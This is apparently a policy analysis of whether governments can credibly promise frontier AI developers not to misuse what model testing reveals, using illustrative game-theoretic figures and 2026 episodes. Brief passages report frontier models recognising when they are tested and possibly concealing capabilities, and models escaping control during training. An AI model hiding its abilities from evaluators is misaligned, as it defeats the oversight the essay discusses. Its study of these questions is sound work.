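None of these episodes led a developer to withdraw publicly from government testing. Several companies extended their cooperation or asked for more oversight.

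| Episode | What developers did later |
|---|---|
| Pentagon designation, February and March 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new testing agreements in May, and Anthropic let the US government test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch |
| Export directive, June | Anthropic complied within hours and signed the White House accord in September |
| FTC investigation, disclosed in September | In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory audits and for the government to have the power to block training and releases |

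Amodei's proposal is in an Axios article that appears in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The proposal came five weeks after the FTC demanded testimony from his executives, and it is an odd request to make of a government he expects to abuse its powers. Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting rules that only large companies can afford. Developers may also want protection from one another, because a company that slows down alone could lose customers to one that doesn't. For either reason, a developer might ask for regulation even if it doubted that officials would treat it fairly.

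Continued cooperation is therefore weak evidence that frontier developers trust the government. A utility that expects regulators to cut its prices can stop building, but a developer that refuses to have its models tested may lose government contracts and attract the attention of export officials, so it could keep taking part out of fear. The May agreements may also have already been under negotiation when the Pentagon designated Anthropic, and Anthropic, the company harmed by that decision, was not among the three that signed them.

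Developers can appear cooperative while revealing less to governments, as *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) shows. Anthropic had given METR internal data and documents for a report on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the report's redactions, White, who heads Anthropic's operations in Britain and Ireland, declined to provide the full version. She accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.

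White said the passages were missing because they could help competitors. She did not mention any fear of how officials might use them, and she said Anthropic wanted to continue its work with the UK's AI Security Institute. The letter is therefore not evidence that the American episodes made the company more secretive. However, a private evaluator saw material that elected representatives could not see.

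A real test would need records that governments and developers rarely publish. Researchers would want to know whether, after June 2026, companies handed over fewer models with the safeguards removed, gave evaluators less time, or reported fewer near misses that nobody else had noticed. They would also have to separate the effect of fear of the government from the effects of worries about competitors and the growing danger of the models. Without such records, outsiders can't tell a developer that still sends every new model to CAISI but has stopped reporting its near misses from one that hides nothing.

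## Would reputation alone make promises to frontier AI developers credible?

Frontier AI developers are better protected than power companies in one respect, because what a government learns about their models soon goes out of date. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, points out that a week after OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, surprised its first users, the company revealed it was already using a better one internally.

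The earlier formula for plant that wears out gives a rough idea of how much this helps. Suppose what a government learns from a developer loses half its value each year, so x = 0.5. With δ = 0.95 and L = 2, a government that breaks its promise loses about 36 in future cooperation, well above the temptation of 15. The promise holds as long as old knowledge loses at least 3.2% of its value a year. These numbers are still invented, because nobody has measured the quantities for AI, and applying them to AI developers is an inference from the theory.

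Data centres last much longer than models. Their owners replace the chips every few years, but the buildings and power connections can last for decades. A state that attracts a data centre with a tax break is in the same position as a utility regulator once the building is finished. If 2% of the data centre wears out each year and demand for computing grows by 30%, the state loses about 33 by breaking its promise, because it will soon want more data centres. If demand stops growing, the state loses only 11, which is too little to make the promise credible.

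The other conditions are less favourable to developers. Each row of the table changes one thing in the model-access example and keeps x at 0.5.

| Change to the example | Today's value of the future loss | Does it cover the temptation of 15? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | Yes |
| Officials care only about their years in office, and stay each year with probability 0.9 | 10.3 | No |
| The same officials stay with probability 0.5 | 1.2 | No |
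| Each year there is a 10% chance that the government stops needing developers' cooperation | 10.3 | No |
| Only a third of the cooperation disappears after a breach | 12.1 | No |
| Developers recognize 3 breaches in 10 | 10.9 | No |
| The law can force developers to provide 60% of what cooperation is worth | 14.5 | No |

### How long will the government care?

Rapid progress can't make up for impatient officials. Even if old knowledge became worthless immediately, officials with a 0.9 probability of staying each year would lose only 11.8 by breaking their promise. With x at 0.5, that probability would have to be about 0.94 for the promise to be credible, which means an average of more than sixteen years in office.

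The Americans in charge of AI policy have not lasted nearly that long. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, reports that the centre's director was out within days of starting in April 2026 and that his replacement resigned after a few months. In November, *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Sean Cairncross had been removed. Leicht had listed him among the officials who thought they were in charge of AI policy.

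Those officials don't make the final decision, because a president can keep or break a promise whoever runs the testing centre. But a president who counted only the next two years would lose about 2.3 by breaking it. The centre's budget suggests that the government doesn't value cooperation very highly. According to La Nación, the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. This is only weak evidence about L, since other agencies also test models.

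A government may also break its promise because it expects AI developments to soon end its need for developers' trust. It might expect to take over the industry after a catastrophe, or believe that one decisive advance would make later models irrelevant. In the example, a 6% chance each year that the government stops needing developers' trust, or 46% over ten years, is enough to make a patient government break its promise. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, assume a real possibility that AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did within a decade. They don't give a probability, and they expect such AI to need more government oversight. If developers' help became more valuable as models improved, the government would lose more by breaking its promise. With L at 4 instead of 2, the future loss would be about 21 even with a 10% yearly chance that the relationship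 ends, and the government would keep its promise.

### Who would notice a breach, and who could stop it?

There are only a handful of frontier developers, so each can follow how the government treats the others. But the government can single one out while its competitors carry on, as happened when the Pentagon turned against Anthropic. Leicht doubts that developers would resist much. He expects that OpenAI and Anthropic won't sue, because that would endanger their plans to sell shares, and that Meta and xAI won't risk their relationships with the administration. This may be too pessimistic, since Anthropic did sue over the Pentagon's decision.

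Secrecy makes a breach harder to recognize. In the example, the government keeps its promises only if developers notice at least 41% of breaches. If officials restrict a model for classified reasons, other developers can't tell whether the officials broke a promise or found a real danger. The terms of cooperation may be secret too. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had completed its framework for testing models' hacking abilities. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House did not publish the framework, so outsiders can't check whether officials follow it. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, which makes its work harder to judge.

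One agency can undo another's promise. CAISSI needs developers to keep showing it their models, but a prosecutor can demand documents without their cooperation. If the prosecutor gains the 15 and CAISSI loses the 36, fear of losing trust doesn't restrain the prosecutor. States may have even less reason to protect a federal testing program, and CAISSI's promises wouldn't bind a state attorney general. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

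Several small risks can add up to a large one for the developer. The company in the earlier example, which was deciding whether to confess an old violation, kept quiet once the chance of losing its leniency passed 4%. If four authorities each have an independent 2% chance of using the confession against it, the total risk is nearly 8%, so the company keeps quiet even though it would have trusted any one of them alone.

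La Nación reports that the government recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference, while supporters hope for more influence and money. The change could make the government's promises more or less credible. A president who controlled every federal agency would suffer all the harm from lost trust and could order prosecutors to respect CAISSI's promises. But test results would also reach people with more reasons to use them.

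### Can the law compel candour?

If a government can force developers to open their records, it loses less when they stop sharing them voluntarily. Suppose the law could secure 60% of the value of cooperation in the example. L would fall from 2 to 0.8, and even a patient government would gain by breaking its promise. The government would then have most of the access it wanted, but developers would have less reason to believe its promises about how it would use that access.

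The law can't easily secure the rest. A company can hand over every document an inspector requests without mentioning a strange result that nobody asked about. Leicht expects that if the National Security Agency put its own people in a developer's internal chat channel, "the channel would go quiet". This is one observer's guess, but it fits the theory, because passing remarks are the easiest kind of cooperation to withdraw without breaking a rule. The government already depends on this willingness. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, federal guidance for developers whose models escape their controls during training is voluntary, including the advice to notify the government.

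Candour from developers may become more valuable as models improve. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, cites research in which frontier models recognised with up to 80% accuracy when they were being tested. He argues that compulsory testing is necessary but not sufficient if a model can conceal what it can do. To discover such concealment, testers would probably need training records and help from engineers who had noticed something odd.

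Rost gives the UK's AI Security Institute his lowest rating for the power to correct a dangerous system, because it can't block a release or force companies to disclose anything, and companies can withdraw access at any time. These weaknesses make its promises easier to believe, because the institute gains little by betraying a developer it can't punish, and it could lose its access. NASA's lack of power over pilots has a similar effect. Developers still face some risk, because other parts of the British government could use what the institute learns, and Rost notes that the institute's mandate changed twice in its first 15 months.

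A government can also get candid information from employees without the company's agreement. Winter and Bullock recommend protecting workers who report serious dangers to a designated agency, even if nobody has broken a law. California protects reports of catastrophic risk only when they come from staff whose job is to assess or manage those risks. Broader protection would make dangers harder to hide, but the government would also depend less on the company's trust. The company would then need a court or a law to protect it where it had previously relied on the government's reputation.

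### Government testers and embedded evaluators

Governments can inspect a developer directly, rely on outside evaluators, or license private companies to regulate it. Each arrangement makes some promises easier to believe than others.

| Arrangement | Promise it makes easier to believe | Promise it leaves in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Government staff test the models | Officials will act quickly if they find a danger | Officials won't use the findings to punish the developer |
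| Outside evaluators work inside the company | Internal records won't routinely reach officials | Evaluators will see everything they need and publish bad news |
| Licensed private regulators oversee the company | Specialists outside the government will judge safety | The government will keep paying regulators for good work |

Leicht prefers outside evaluators to government staff. He thinks they have more expertise and better relations with developers' safety teams, and that they could serve whichever agency ends up in charge of AI policy. He also wants separation between officials and private companies, because he fears that officials who suspect a problem will otherwise overreact by imposing export controls or sending in the National Security Agency.

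Anthropic has gone furthest in this direction. In October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly challenge a redaction. Evaluators with less access have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

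OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16. ITPro reports that the evaluators may see source code, training data and unfinished models where their work requires it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. He accepts that they may satisfy the weaker commitment in the White House accord.

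These arrangements depend on the developers' promises, which a company may be tempted to break as soon as an evaluator finds something embarrassing. Financial ties are another problem. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture, directly and already had a business partnership with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that no one who has significant other business with a developer should evaluate that developer.

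Leicht thinks a government mandate would help, because evaluators could be tougher if developers could no longer choose whether to admit them. But he also wants evaluators to carry out investigations for the government and to have an official they can call about an urgent danger. The closer those ties become, the more a developer's staff may treat outside evaluators as government inspectors, and the evaluators could lose the rapport that makes them useful.

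### A market for private regulators

Under a third proposal (Clark and Hadfield, 2019), the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and every AI company must hire one. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how the government should pay these regulators.

The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. A regulator can spend 1 on better tools, which give it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, or spend nothing and catch none. Companies see its choice and then compete in pairs to release a new system. An unsafe company works faster but risks a disaster that would make it lose the prize. If a regulator catches it, the company must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

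Bova and colleagues compared two ways of paying. A *bounty* rewards a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. A *vigilant incentive* pays every regulator but takes the money back if it let an unsafe company through. With a payment of 1.2, the regulator's profits are:

| What companies do | Bounty, with better tools | Bounty, without | Vigilant incentive, with better tools | Vigilant incentive, without |
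|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never act safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Act safely only if the regulator has better tools | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows why bounties fail. A regulator with good tools deters companies from acting unsafely, so it has nobody to catch and can't recover its costs. It then stops investing, and companies become unsafe again. A vigilant incentive instead pays the regulator for keeping companies safe.

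Bova and colleagues then simulated how regulators and companies would behave if they copied more successful competitors and occasionally tried something new. Bounties made almost no difference. Vigilant incentives led many regulators to invest and made companies safer in the cases that matter most, where society would gain from caution but competition pushes companies to take risks. They didn't always work, because if companies always act safely, a regulator makes more money by letting its tools lapse, and companies can then become unsafe again.

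A government regulator with the same 60% detection rate removed all unsafe behaviour in those cases, but it also slowed companies down when the risks were low enough that society would have preferred speed. Private regulators did better overall when nobody knew how large the risks were, because they tended to stop investing where they couldn't deter anyone. This advantage depends on assuming that a government regulator always works at full effort and never learns that the risks are low. It also shrinks if outsiders would suffer much of the harm from a disaster, because too much caution is then less bad for society.

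The model is theoretical and isn't backed by field data. Its fifty companies, which copy one another, are also very different from a few that study the government closely. More importantly for trust, the government in the model always pays what it promised. A real government could wait until a regulator had bought its tools, then claim that the regulator had missed something and refuse to pay. At a payment of 1.2, a regulator that sees more than a one-in-six chance of this won't invest. Licensing private regulators therefore creates a new hold-up problem, with the regulator in the utility's position.

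Bova and colleagues say the government would have to monitor AI companies itself to know whether a private regulator had missed anything. They also expect companies to pay more to regulators likely to judge them favourably. Winter and Bullock add that somebody has to license and supervise private regulators, and that only a government can force every company to follow a standard.

### Should governments keep their options open?

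Winter and Bullock argue that governments should not commit to detailed AI rules yet. Their reasons are that nobody knows what future models will be able to do, and that governments need years to hire experts and build secure ways of handling information. They recommend spending heavily on this capacity now while avoiding rules that would slow development. They also recommend that governments require companies to report on their models, then add audits, and they suggest that governments could write rules that take effect only if a stated danger appears.

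Rules can go out of date quickly. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run reportedly cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock also opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US Senate rejected 99 to 1 in 2025. The ban would in effect have promised developers a decade without state regulation before anyone knew what regulation might be needed.

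The same uncertainty is also a reason to make promises binding. If officials don't know what the dangers are, they depend on developers to tell them, and developers who fear the consequences will say less. A government that refuses to limit its own choices may therefore have less of the information it needs to choose well.

Winter and Bullock think reporting places very little burden on companies. Under an abandoned American proposal, they write, about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. But this ignores what might happen to a company if a prosecutor read the email. They do, however, describe the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an apparent abuse of power, and they decline to recommend wider emergency powers even though a government might need them in a real crisis.

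The disagreement shrinks if a government limits how it may use what developers reveal but stays free to respond to danger. Suppose a test finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model. Stopping the release is worth 50 to the government, and fining the developer and publicizing its failure are worth another 10. If the government had promised to do none of these things, it would gain 60 by breaking its promise, and even a patient government would do so. If it had promised only not to fine the developer or publicize its failure, it could stop the release without breaking its word. Breaking that narrower promise would gain it only 10, which is less than the 36 a patient government would lose in the future, and just less than the 10.3 that officials would lose if they stay each year with probability 0.9.

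The government could promise not to use findings from voluntary tests to fine or prosecute a developer. Officials could still delay a release if the model exceeded a published danger threshold and a reviewer with security clearance confirmed the result. A developer that hid or falsified evidence would lose its protection. CAISI's reputation can't restrain other federal agencies or the states, so Congress would have to write the promise into law to bind them.

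Even then, a developer with a dangerous model might keep quiet to avoid the delay. Suppose the delay would cost it 20, and it would have to pay 60 if caught hiding the danger. It would come forward only if it thought the chance of getting caught was at least one in three. The government would therefore still need inspectors or whistleblowers to uncover dangers that the developer didn't disclose.
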